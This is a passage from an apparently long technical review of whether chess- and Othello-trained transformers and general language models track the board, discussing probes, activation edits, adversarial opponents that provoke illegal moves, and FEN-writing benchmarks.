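Ordinary training may do little to prevent this. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look up any earlier token, so next-token prediction doesn't force it to summarise the past in a single state. They add a second training task, predicting the network's next activations from its current activations and the next token. They prove that a network that did both tasks perfectly would carry everything relevant to the future in its current activations. *Toward Consistent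 World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several future tokens at once also raises compression scores on the shortest-path rides.

### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT from the previous section.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
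|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Random | 98% | 99% | 100% |

Detours had the same effect as in Manhattan. Replacing 1 percent of the moves with random legal ones reduced the share of fully legal games from the championship model from 100 to 66 percent, and replacing 10 percent reduced it to 5 percent. For the model trained on random games, the share stayed at 96 percent or above at every rate tested.

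The result for random games is the best evidence in the study that next-token training can produce nearly consistent predictions. The championship result gives more reason to doubt that Chess-GPT's predictions are consistent, because Chess-GPT also learned from human games. But Chess-GPT was trained on far more games, so we can't infer its score from this one.

### What a model builds on when it learns something new

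In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models further on small new tasks (fine-tuning) and observed how the models generalised. A model that organises games by their boards should apply a new fact about one game to every other game that reaches the same board.

They randomly labelled each board in a set of Othello boards 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled move sequences, and recorded the labels it predicted for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 random labellings. If the model bases its predictions on the board, sequences that lead to the same board should always get the same label, and sequences that lead to different boards should agree only by chance. The test depends only on whether two boards are the same, so it isn't affected by whether pieces are described as "white" or "mine", a choice that changed the Othello probe scores.

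On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training made the network more likely to treat different boards as the same, even though its top predicted move was legal 99.9 percent of the time.

The trained network was worse at telling different boards apart when they had the same legal moves, with a separation score of 0.46, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves differed. In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict the whole board. When the models predicted the wrong board, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The researchers conclude that the models recover enough of the board to work out the legal next moves. Next-token training on random games rewards precisely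 that, although two boards with the same legal moves now may allow different ones later.

Two details limit this conclusion. The labelled sequences were at most ten moves long, and all were reorderings of the opening moves that lead to one board, so the boards were unusually similar. The researchers chose them so that a model couldn't succeed just by noticing which moves had occurred. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, separation rose to 0.85 while the score for equal boards fell to 0.58.

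The trained transformer also did clearly better on tasks that depend on disc colours. After fine-tuning to predict which colour has more discs, it was 95.6 percent accurate, compared with 75.4 percent for the untrained one. A network that had kept only the legal moves would be unlikely to do so well. The transformer can evidently use the colours, as the Othello probes indicated, but with little data it tends to generalise from other features.

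### Chess positions reached by two move orders

Both of the original tests carry over to chess through transpositions, which are different move orders that lead to the same position. Here is one from a popular opening:

- 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3
- 1.c4 Nf6 2.d4 e6 3.Nf3

In both cases, White has pawns on c4 and d4 and a knight on f3, and Black has a knight on f6 and a pawn on e6. It is Black's turn, both sides have full castling rights because no king or rook has moved, and no en passant capture is possible because the last move was a knight move. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) requires equal positions in its chess experiments to have the same side to move, castling rights and en passant rights, and these two do. Their move counters also match.

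In the compression test, the model would write continuations after one move order, and a researcher would check whether it also accepts them after the other. One natural continuation is 3...Bb4+, a bishop check that is possible because Black's pawn has left e7.

Some pairs look like transpositions but aren't, and these make good material for the distinction test:

| Move order A | Move order B | What differs | Separating continuation |
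|---|---|---|---|
| 1.e4 a6 2.e5 d5 | 1.e4 d5 2.e5 a6 | En passant | 3.exd6, legal only after A |
| 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Rg1 Rg8 3.Rh1 Rh8 | 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Ng1 Ng8 3.Nf3 Nf6 | Castling rights | 4.g3 g6 5.Bg2 Bg7 6.O-O, legal only after B |

In the en passant pair, the players make the same four moves in two different orders, and the pieces end up on the same squares. White's pawn on e5 can capture en passant only if Black's pawn has just advanced from d7 to d5, as it has in order A.

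In order A of the castling pair, the rooks have moved and come back, so neither player can castle on that side of the board any more. The legal next moves are still the same in both orders, because White's bishop on f1 blocks castling for now. It takes at least five single moves to tell the two states apart, so a test of only the next move would miss the difference.

In a chess version of this test, a fixed probability threshold for a model trained on human games would reject many legal moves that people rarely play. The order of moves may also carry information about the players, and Karvonen's probes for playing strength suggest that Chess-GPT detects such information. The model could therefore reasonably give 3...Bb4+ a higher probability after one order than after the other. But no difference between players could justify giving an illegal move a high probability after one order and almost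 none after the other, so a researcher would count only inconsistencies of that kind. The researcher would also need many pairs of move orders from unfamiliar games, since a model could have learned both orders of a popular opening separately.

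## Twenty-four chess models tested with adversarial games

Balogh and Jelasity tested 24 chess models by letting an opponent search for legal games in which the model breaks the rules, rather than choosing pairs of move orders in advance. In results published in February 2026, they concluded that none of the models is sound, and that in most of them the board read by a probe plays no causal role in predicting the next move. The second conclusion appears to contradict the edits to Chess-GPT, where deleting a piece from the activations changed the moves.

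### The models and their training

All 24 models have the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers, 768 activations per layer and 86 million weights. They read games in UCI notation, with one token for each square. This notation doesn't mark checks, so the models cannot rely on the plus sign as Chess-GPT did.

Balogh and Jelasity trained four models on each of six sets of games. Three sets consist of random legal moves and contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games. The other three are 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White against programs of varying strength, and the 16 million human games from Lichess that Chess-GPT was also trained on. They removed every game longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn separately.

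The four models for each set differ in their training objective. One learned ordinary next-token prediction. Another learned to match a distribution that gives equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and then to every legal destination from the chosen square. This distribution objective trains the model directly on which moves are legal, including moves that no player made in the training games.

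The remaining two models combine these objectives with a joint probe, a linear board probe attached to the last layer and trained together with the network. This training also adjusts the network's weights to make the board easier to read. It supplies the true board after every move, so a joint probe's accuracy doesn't measure what a network learns from moves alone.

### Soundness and the five opponents

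Let s be a legal sequence of moves, W(s) the set of legal next moves, and M(a|s) the probability that the model gives to move a. In the main experiments, the model's choice m(s) is simply the continuation it finds most probable. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal s with W(s) ≠ ∅

The condition W(s) ≠ ∅ excludes finished games, which have no legal next move. Unlike the compression and distinction tests, the definition needs no probability threshold, because it depends only on the model's most probable move. A sound model could give an illegal move a probability of 40 percent, as long as some legal move was more probable.

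Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result showing that nobody can guarantee a model will learn a set of rules from examples well enough to produce every legal sequence and no illegal ones. A more recent result shows that, under reasonable assumptions, a model can learn to be sound, meaning that it produces only legal sequences.

To look for counterexamples, an opponent plays White against the model and makes only legal moves. In each position, it gives every legal move a score and plays the move with the highest one. The five opponents score moves differently:

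- The illegal-move opponent looks one reply ahead. Its score for move a is the highest probability that the model would then give to any illegal reply, or max M(b|sa) over all b not in W(sa).
- The probe-directed opponent uses the probe's error. Its score is L(sa), the loss of the board probe after move a, which is large when the probe gives low probability to the true contents of the squares.
- The detour opponent, borrowed from Vafa and colleagues, plays the legal move that the model considers least probable.
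- The random opponent picks any legal move.
- The friendly opponent plays the legal move that the model considers most probable.

Suppose White has 30 legal moves. The illegal-move opponent tries each one on a copy of the game, checks the model's probabilities for Black's reply, and plays the move after which an illegal reply is most likely. The probe-directed opponent tries the same 30 moves but looks only at the board that the probe reads. If the model chooses its moves from that board, positions that confuse the probe should also lead to illegal moves.

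Balogh and Jelasity played 1,000 games with each pairing, starting from different openings of 10 single moves taken from the model's training games. The opponent succeeds as soon as the model makes an illegal move or predicts that the game is over when it isn't.

### How often the opponents succeed

The usual measure is the percentage of legal moves in ordinary test games that the models had not seen. It was between 99.75 and 99.98 percent for the models trained on the large datasets, and 95 to 97 percent for those trained on only 500,000 games. The next table gives the share of games in which each opponent succeeded against models trained on next-token prediction.

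| Opponent | Random, 500,000 games | Random, 2 million | Random, 10 million | Lichess, 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% | about 39% |
| Random | 95.4% | 85.4% | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| Detour | 94.6% | 84.1% | 51.6% | about 7% |
| Probe-directed | 88.6% | 77.9% | 54.1% | about 6% |
| Friendly | 41.9% | 40.8% | 17.2% | 28.7% |

None of the 24 models is sound. Larger datasets made the models more robust, but adding a joint probe made little difference. With a joint probe, the model trained on 10 million random games still lost to the illegal-move opponent in 97.6 percent of games.

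A success rate for whole games can make a model look worse than it is at any one move. Against the illegal-move opponent, games with this joint-probe model lasted 50 single moves on average after the opening. The model made about half of those moves, so roughly one in 25 of its moves was illegal, compared with about one in 670 in ordinary games. The opponent made errors much more common, but the great majority of the model's moves were still legal. One error disproves soundness, but it doesn't show that the model has lost track of the board altogether.

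The results don't depend on the model always choosing its most probable move. When Balogh and Jelasity had the models draw from their four most probable tokens instead, most opponents succeeded more often. Against the Lichess model, the illegal-move opponent's success rate rose to 65 percent. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 more models using LLaMA, a different transformer design, and found these even less sound.

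### Wrong endings and long games

Many successes don't involve an illegal move. Against the joint-probe model trained on 10 million random games, the illegal-move opponent succeeded in 97.6 percent of games. It forced an illegal move in 45.2 percent of games and a wrongly predicted ending in 50.1 percent. The paper doesn't explain the remaining 2.3 percent.

Ending a game prematurely violates the rules, because all the random training games finish by checkmate, stalemate or one of the drawing rules, never by resignation. But a model could make this mistake even with every piece on the right square. For example, it might mistake a check for checkmate or miscount how often a position has occurred and wrongly treat the game as a draw.

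In the Lichess data, 70 percent of games end early, mostly because a player resigns or the players agree to a draw, so a model that ends the game after a bad mistake may just be imitating people. The next-token Lichess model ended the game wrongly in 21.2 percent of its games against the friendly opponent and made an illegal move in 3.0 percent. The illegal-move opponent presumably succeeded against this model mostly by causing illegal moves, since Balogh and Jelasity don't list this pairing among the exceptions where wrong endings dominate.

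Many of the models trained on the distribution objective make legal moves until the game passes 150 single moves, the longest length in their training data, and then fail abruptly. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't represent the board abstractly, independent of game length. But GPT-2 models learn a separate code for each place in the text, and training never adjusts the codes for places it doesn't reach. The network would therefore receive meaningless input past that length, however well it had tracked the board until then. The LLaMA models encode place differently, and some can still make legal moves beyond 150, as Balogh and Jelasity also note.

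This affects comparisons between models. The random opponent succeeded in 91.4 percent of games against the Lichess model trained on the distribution objective, but in only 10.7 percent against the next-token version. Games averaged 132 single moves with the first model and 50 with the second. The next-token model imitates human players, so it probably checkmates a random opponent quickly, before it has had much opportunity to go wrong. The other model plays legal moves whether or not they help it win, so its games often reach the lengths at which it fails. Errors per move, reported separately for games below 150 moves, would make a fairer comparison.

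### Random openings for the Lichess model

The next-token Lichess model did much better against the illegal-move opponent than the models trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model was returning to familiar positions, because it gives most of its probability to a few good moves. To check, they repeated the test after random legal openings that were not in the training data.

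| Opening | Illegal-move | Random | Probe-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 single moves from training games | about 39% | 10.7% | about 6% |
| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 24.4% | 8.0% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 36.0% | 14.8% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 49.5% | 24.5% |

Every opponent in the table became more successful as the random opening grew longer. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model hasn't learned the general rules for how positions change.

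Some of the increase may be due to length instead of unfamiliar positions. Lichess games in the training data last 70 single moves on average, so after a 60-move opening the model is soon continuing games longer than most it was trained on. Openings of 60 moves taken from human games would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report that test. The jump from 39 to 67 percent is harder to explain by length, since those openings differ by only 10 moves. That jump is good evidence that the model's ability to play legal moves depends partly on familiar positions, so its 99.85 percent rate of legal moves in ordinary games overstates how well it knows the rules.

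### Probes that rely on empty squares

Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate linear probe for each model that had no joint probe. Like the joint probes, these read the last layer after each completed move and label pieces white or black. Besides square accuracy, the researchers report piece accuracy, which counts only squares that are occupied or that the probe predicts are occupied. The table gives both for the next-token models.

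| Training games | Separate probe, squares | Separate probe, pieces | Joint probe, squares | Joint probe, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 84.2% | 60.1% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Random, 2 million | 91.8% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 90.1% | 74.7% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 96.4% | 88.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
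| Lichess, 16 million | 97.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Across all 12 models with separate probes, square accuracy ranged from 82 to 97 percent and piece accuracy from 56 to 93 percent. Both measures count the same errors, but piece accuracy leaves out the empty squares that the probe correctly calls empty.

The gap between square accuracy and piece accuracy grows towards the end of a game. Suppose eight pieces remain and the probe misses four of them, calling their squares empty. It still labels 60 of 64 squares correctly, or 94 percent, but its piece accuracy is only 50 percent. Balogh and Jelasity's probes became worse at finding pieces as the game went on, while their square accuracy stayed high. Giving squares with pieces 2 to 20 times as much weight in training raised piece accuracy slightly but did not make the probe-directed opponent more effective.

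Chess-GPT's score of 0.98 on pieces that had moved suggests that its probe depended much less on empty squares. Balogh and Jelasity may have made the board harder to read by using the last layer and a single probe for both colours, whereas Karvonen used the best layer and trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns. By the last layer, a network has nearly finished predicting its next token and may have discarded some information about the board.

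The joint probe for the model trained on 10 million random games scores 1.0000 to four decimal places in ordinary random games, so it gets fewer than one square in 20,000 wrong. That is an average of at most 0.0032 errors per board, so at least 99.7 percent of the boards must be entirely correct. Yet the illegal-move opponent can make the same model break the rules almost every time. A nearly perfect board at the last layer doesn't guarantee legal moves, though the paper doesn't report how accurate the probe remained in the adversarial games.

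### What the probe-directed opponent shows

Balogh and Jelasity give three arguments that the decoded board has little causal role. The most direct is that the probe-directed opponent is weak. It leads games into positions where the probe makes more errors, but against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54.1 percent of games, while an opponent moving at random succeeded in 67.3 percent.

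Their breakdown of the errors weakens this argument, although they don't draw that conclusion. If only illegal moves count as successes, the probe-directed opponent succeeded in 13.4 percent of those games and the random opponent in 9.3 percent. The probe-directed opponent also caused more illegal moves than the random one against 11 of the 12 models trained on random games, though in one case by only 0.1 percentage points.

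The random opponent's total of 67.3 percent is higher mostly because of failures that the paper counts neither as illegal moves nor as wrong endings, which account for 41.6 percentage points. These failures are most common where games last longest, so many of them probably happened after 150 moves. If so, they are very weak evidence about whether the models understand the board.

Positions that confuse the probe are therefore somewhat more likely to produce illegal moves, but this isn't good evidence that the model uses the decoded board. The detour opponent, which doesn't use the probe, forced illegal moves in 25.6 percent of games against the same model. Both opponents may succeed mainly by reaching unusual positions.

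A model that did use the board would probably also show only a loose connection, because the probe's loss adds up errors over all 64 squares, and most of those squares don't affect whether the next move is legal.

### Gradients in 768 dimensions

The second argument is based on comparing two gradients at the last layer, where the same 768 activations feed both the probe and the output that predicts the next token. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase that output's loss fastest. Balogh and Jelasity reasoned that if the two outputs depended on the same information, their gradients should have similar directions.

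They measured cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) over 10,000 games for each model. The 24 models averaged between 0.966 and 1.000, which corresponds to average similarities between 0 and 0.034. They infer that the two outputs rely on independent parts of the representation.

But unrelated directions in such a large space are nearly always close to perpendicular. For two random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity has a standard deviation of about

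1 / √768 ≈ 0.036

We would therefore expect a value near zero even without any special separation between the board and the prediction. It shows that the gradients aren't strongly aligned, but two outputs can use the same information without aligned gradients. The next-token gradient depends on which move the player happened to make, while the probe's gradient depends on the squares the probe is least certain about. Once a joint probe is almost perfect, its gradient reflects only tiny remaining errors.

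Averaging can also hide a connection. If the gradients had a similarity of 0.3 in half the positions and −0.3 in the other half, the mean would be zero, even though the board might affect every prediction, sometimes in the direction that corrects the probe and sometimes in the opposite direction. Researchers could measure this by shifting the activations along the probe's directions and recording how the move probabilities change.

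### Illegal moves that the decoded board also forbids

For the third argument, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the illegal moves provoked by the probe-directed opponent were legal on the board that the probe decoded at the time. If the model had been following a mistaken board and the probe had decoded that board correctly, the move should have been legal on it.

| Training games | Legal on the separate probe's board | Legal on the joint probe's board |
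|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 38.6% | 36.5% |
| Random, 2 million | 27.9% | 10.7% |
| Random, 10 million | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 30.5% | 25.8% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 19.3% | 2.3% |

These figures are for next-token models and use the ratio as defined in the paper's caption. The main text reverses the definition, but its argument makes sense only with the caption's version. For the Lichess model with a joint probe, 97.7 percent of the illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board, so misplaced pieces on that board can't explain them.

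This is the most informative of the three arguments because it shows that the network can make a move that contradicts the board decoded from its own activations. However, that board may still influence the choice of move. Suppose a black knight stands between its king and a white bishop, so that moving the knight would expose the king. A model could represent all three pieces on the right squares and use that representation to find an otherwise good knight move, but not detect that the move is illegal.

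The errors Balogh and Jelasity observed are at least compatible with this explanation. They sorted the errors into seven types and consider only two to be clear signs of a wrong board, namely moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. Two other types were among the most common in every model. One is trying to move a piece that can't move, for instance because it is blocked or can't stop a check. The other is a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and castling illegally. Both types could come from faulty rules, a wrong board or a wrong record of the game's history, so their frequency alone doesn't show what caused them.

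The percentages also depend strongly on the probe's accuracy. If a probe reads the true board perfectly, every illegal move is also illegal on the decoded board, whether or not the model uses that board. A low percentage for a joint probe therefore partly reflects the probe's accuracy.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the legal moves on the decoded board with the moves to which the model gave a probability of at least 1 percent. In the next-token models with joint probes, the decoded board gave the correct legal moves, but the moves the model favored matched them less well. Some of this mismatch is expected in a model that predicts human games well, since people rarely play most legal moves.

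### Why both studies could be right

The probes and gradients in this study come only from the last layer. In Chess-GPT, edits at the last layer also did almost nothing, while edits in the middle layers had a large effect. Both sets of results may be correct, but about different parts of a network. The middle layers could build a board and use it to select moves, and a record of the board could remain in the activations after the network has used it. A probe at the last layer would then recover the correct board, but that record would have little influence on the output.

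*MetaOthello* (2026) studied transformers trained on Othello with different sets of rules. It similarly explains that its edits at the last of the eight layers come too late to redirect the computation.

The same reasoning could explain why joint probes did not improve legal play. Training may have taught the network to make the board readable at the last layer without changing how the earlier layers choose moves. A joint probe attached to a middle layer might have a different effect, because later layers could use the improved board representation.

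The decisive layers can come late in a network rather than in the middle. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a language model trained by reinforcement learning to choose moves on written boards. The researchers took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and replaced the model's activations for one board with those for the other. At layer 25 of 28, the replacement made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without it. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

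That experiment doesn't quite show that the board itself matters so late. By layer 25 the network may already have computed its move, and replacing all the activations could transfer that move instead of the board. Changing a single piece comes closer to separating these possibilities.

A similar model gives a more specific reason to expect that the earlier layers of these chess models contain a board representation that influences their moves. Davis and colleagues successfully edited a model that had the same number of layers and activations and also learned from Lichess games in UCI notation. Its training set was much larger and the two teams used different tests, so the result may not carry over. But Balogh and Jelasity's evidence doesn't rule out the same effect in their models, because they didn't edit the activations of any layer.

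### Edits at every layer of the same models

Editing the board representation in each of the 12 layers would decide between the explanations. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) released all 48 GPT-2 and LLaMA models and the 24 separately trained probes in *chess-models*, so anyone can run the experiment on the networks they based their conclusion on. The released probes cover only the last layer, so the other layers would need new probes, preferably with relative as well as absolute labels.

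The models trained on the distribution objective are particularly suitable because they learned to give all legal moves equal probability. If a piece is deleted, they should add every newly legal move and drop every newly illegal one. Researchers could then compare the whole set of moves, as they do in Othello.

A chess experiment could follow *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, which edits an Othello model's board representation at every layer, at the latest point in the game text. The chess version should also edit one layer at a time, since only that would show at which layers the board representation affects the model's predictions. In UCI notation, the edit would have to stay in place while the model predicts both the starting square and the destination.

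If edits in the middle layers produced the right new moves but edits at the last layer did not, the decoded board would have a causal role in these models, and Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion would hold only for the last layer. If edits failed at every layer, their broader conclusion would be much stronger, provided that the same method worked on Chess-GPT and several edit strengths gave the same result.

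The same edits could show why the models make illegal moves. In a position where the opponent has just forced an error, researchers could strengthen the middle layers' representation of what is actually on each square, then have the model choose a move again. If the new move were legal, a weak or mistaken representation of the board probably caused the error. If the model repeated the illegal move, the cause would more likely be how it applies the rules.

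## General-purpose language models asked to state the board

The chess models in the previous sections can only continue a game, so researchers have to infer what information about the board they contain from their activations or moves. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o can also answer questions about the position. Its answers are easy to check, because the moves determine the board. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have worked out the position correctly but made a mistake writing it down.

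### Asking through the notation

Toshniwal and colleagues could get a model trained only on moves to predict where a piece might go by ending the text with the piece's starting square, such as "f1". After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, the bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6, and a model that tracks the board should rank these five squares above all others.

They also wanted to test whether a model could name the square a piece stands on now, regardless of where the piece can move next, so they trained one on games in which about 15 percent of the moves began with the letter of the moving piece. The test games contain no such letters until the end, where a final "N" prompts the model to give the square of a knight that can move. In the position above, f3 and b1 are both correct.

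The table shows the results for this model, which uses the GPT-2 architecture and was trained on 200,000 games. The 1,000 test positions are from games it had not seen, after 51 to 100 moves, counting each player's move separately. For a prompt with R correct answers, the last column gives the share of the model's R highest-ranked squares that are correct.

| Prompt | Example | Top answer correct | Top R answers correct |
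|---|---|---|---|
| Type of the piece that moved next | B | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Type of another movable piece | N | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Square of the piece that moved next | f1 | 97.0% | 86.1% |
| Square of another movable piece | f3 | 93.1% | 83.9% |

The model almost always located the piece but was less reliable about where it could go. This suggests that many of its illegal moves came from failing to account for a blocked line or a check rather than from getting the piece's location wrong. Toshniwal and colleagues add that training on real games rewards sensible moves, and that a piece the player wasn't about to move may have only pointless ones.

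These answers come from the model's own output, so no separate classifier could have worked out the piece locations for it. But the prompts leave out pawns and pieces that can't move, and the model learned something about piece locations from the added letters that it would not have learned from a list of moves alone.

Walker and Lyons trained small models to output the whole state, as 75 labels, after every move. They compared a transformer with three kinds of recurrent network, which update a stored summary as each move arrives. The largest versions had 35 to 43 million weights. On human games, they got all 75 labels right in 99.95 to 99.99 percent of positions. On random games cut to the same lengths, they did so in 96.60 to 99.03 percent.

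The full-length random games were much harder. The best model got around 80 percent of states exactly right, and one recurrent design fell from 98.7 percent on the shortened games to 61 percent. Networks far smaller than any chatbot can therefore learn to state the complete board when trained to do so, at least for games about as long as those in their training. General-purpose models have had no comparable training, as far as is publicly known.

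### Writing out the board from a list of moves

Chess programs usually store a position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), and most tests of general models use it too. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) gives the position after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 as an example:

`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The eight groups describe the rows from 8 down to 1, with capital letters for White's pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. "5N2" means five empty squares, a white knight on f3 and two more empty squares. The next fields show that Black is to move, all castling rights remain and no en passant capture is available, and the last two fields are move counters.

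Walker and Lyons mention a benchmark by Cooper (2025) that asks pretrained language models for the exact final position after a list of moves. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, set the same task but scored the answers differently. Their objection to square accuracy is that a board with one king missing is still more than 98 percent correct, although no chess game can continue from it. They therefore compare the moves that the two boards allow:

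p₄ = the share of random four-move continuations from the stated board that are also legal from the true board

They cut 10,000 human games to lengths between 5 and 50 moves and asked GPT-4o to convert each one to FEN. The average score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If every move in a continuation had the same chance of being legal, that chance would have fallen from about 88 to 35 percent, since 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.6 and 0.35⁴ ≈ 0.015. The paper also states that the probability of a legal next move stays near one. If this refers to moves from the stated board, it is hard to reconcile with these figures.

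The average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A score of 0.015 could mean that nearly all the boards were badly wrong, or that 1.5 percent were perfect and the rest useless. One wrong letter in the notation can also reduce a board's score to zero. If GPT-4o placed every piece correctly but wrote "w" instead of "b" for the side to move, it would score zero because every continuation would start with the wrong player.

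Harang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt's wording can change the results substantially, and that a model may have tracked the board even if it fails to write it out. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also lacks a separate stage of long reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning could update the board in the text after every move, instead of having to compute the final position in a single pass through its layers.

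### Updating a board that the prompt supplies

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, gave models an easier task. They provided a position in FEN and a legal sequence of one to five moves, then asked for the resulting FEN. They tested Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, each with and without extra training to follow instructions. All six versions scored 0.0 percent.

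Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models lack an adequate internal model of how chess positions change. The result is poor, but the scoring is strict. A program that returned the original board unchanged would also score zero, even though after one ordinary move it would have 62 of the 64 squares right, or 97 percent. A model could also fail every time because it mishandles one part of the notation, such as the move counters. Exact accuracy gives a nearly correct board the same score as nonsense, but square accuracy would overstate what these models can do. Reporting both, for one move and for five, would show whether errors build up as the models apply more moves.

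Worked examples can help models with this task. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) includes an example for the move Nxe5 that shows which knight moves (the one on f3), what it captures on e5 (a knight), and then the new position. A longer version goes through the board row by row. By following such an example, a model can update the board in a series of small copying steps.

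### Choosing a move with and without the board

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the same 1,000 positions with and without a written board. In Blindfold mode, the model received only the moves so far, as a conversation averaging 47 turns. In the other modes, it received the position in FEN and up to ten recent moves. Bullet mode required an immediate answer. Blitz and Standard allowed reasoning, with Blitz for ordinary models and Standard for "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering.

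The table gives the share of legal moves when the prompt did not list them. All the models date from 2025.

| Model | Board given, immediate answer | Board given, reasoning allowed | Moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (thinking) | – | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | – | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | – | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | – | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.0% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
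| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.2% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.3% | 63.7% | 66.0% |

The thinking models did much worse without the board. Liu and colleagues read the responses of DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao and found that both models struggled to reconstruct the position, especially after more than 90 turns. Thinking models' conversations that ended in a legal move were also significantly shorter on average than those that ended in an illegal one.

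The other four models made legal moves more often without the board than when they had the board and could reason about it. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B mostly looked at the last move in the conversation and continued from there, in a way that resembled guessing rather than tracking the position. This can produce legal moves because the text gives the square a piece has just reached, and moving that piece again is often legal. However, GPT-4.1 played worse without the board, and the share of its moves that were among Stockfish's three best fell from 29.3 percent in Blitz mode to 20.2 percent in Blindfold mode. Unlike GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to reconstruct the board, and it did so in few words.

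A legal move rate of 75 percent is therefore weak evidence that the model tracks the whole board. As with the Othello probes, the rate needs a baseline, which here is how often a simple rule such as "move a recently moved piece again" produces a legal move. The paper doesn't report one.

Some failures may have had little to do with chess. The experiment limited thinking models to 16,384 tokens per answer, and a long reconstruction of the board could have exceeded that limit. In Blindfold mode, when the prompt listed the legal moves, every model in the table chose one of them at least 94 percent of the time, so trouble with the answer format probably doesn't explain most of the errors. This result doesn't rule out the token limit, because a model given the list doesn't need a long reconstruction.

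Liu and colleagues also tested how well models read a board they are given. Each of 200 questions gave a model a position in FEN and asked it to name the piece on one square and list that piece's legal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao named every piece correctly, and o3 named 98.5 percent. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, named 36 percent. The better models could read a written board almost perfectly, and their main difficulty in Blindfold mode was constructing the board.

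Some benchmarks avoid that difficulty. In *LLM Chess* (2025), the model can request the current board and a list of legal moves before it plays. Epoch AI (2025) supplies the position in FEN and asks for the best move. No leading model had reached 40 percent on this test as of 10 December 2025. Scores on these benchmarks depend on chess skill as well as knowledge of where the pieces are, so a low score doesn't show that a model has the board wrong.

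### The same board with different wording

A model may make legal moves in one kind of position or prompt and fail in another. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested this on 600 positions from checkmate puzzles, all given in FEN. One of the models was ChessGPT, a general model with 3 billion weights that other researchers had trained further on chess games and writing about chess. It is unrelated to Karvonen's Chess-GPT. Tang also trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million weights, only on positions paired with their best moves.

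| Model | Training on chess | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | None specifically | 5.5% |
| RedPajama 3B | None specifically | 19.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | Games, puzzles and chess websites | 83.7% |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 54,681 positions from Stockfish games | 28.3% |
| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 98.5% |

Tang attributes the difference between the two KinGPT models to the kind of positions they learned from. That may be partly right, but Woodpecker also had about 240 times as many positions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, a very small network can produce legal moves 98.5 percent of the time on familiar types of positions, so a similar score from a larger model doesn't necessarily reflect broader ability.

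Tang then added a sentence to the prompt with the number of moves to checkmate. With the board unchanged, OpenLLaMA's share of legal moves rose from 5.5 to 20.0 percent, while RedPajama's fell from 19.3 to 3.1 percent. The added sentence doesn't affect which moves are legal, so the score from a single prompt is a poor measure of what a model can read from the board. None of these tests uses an opponent that searches for errors. Such an opponent made illegal moves far more common in the small models that Balogh and Jelasity tested.

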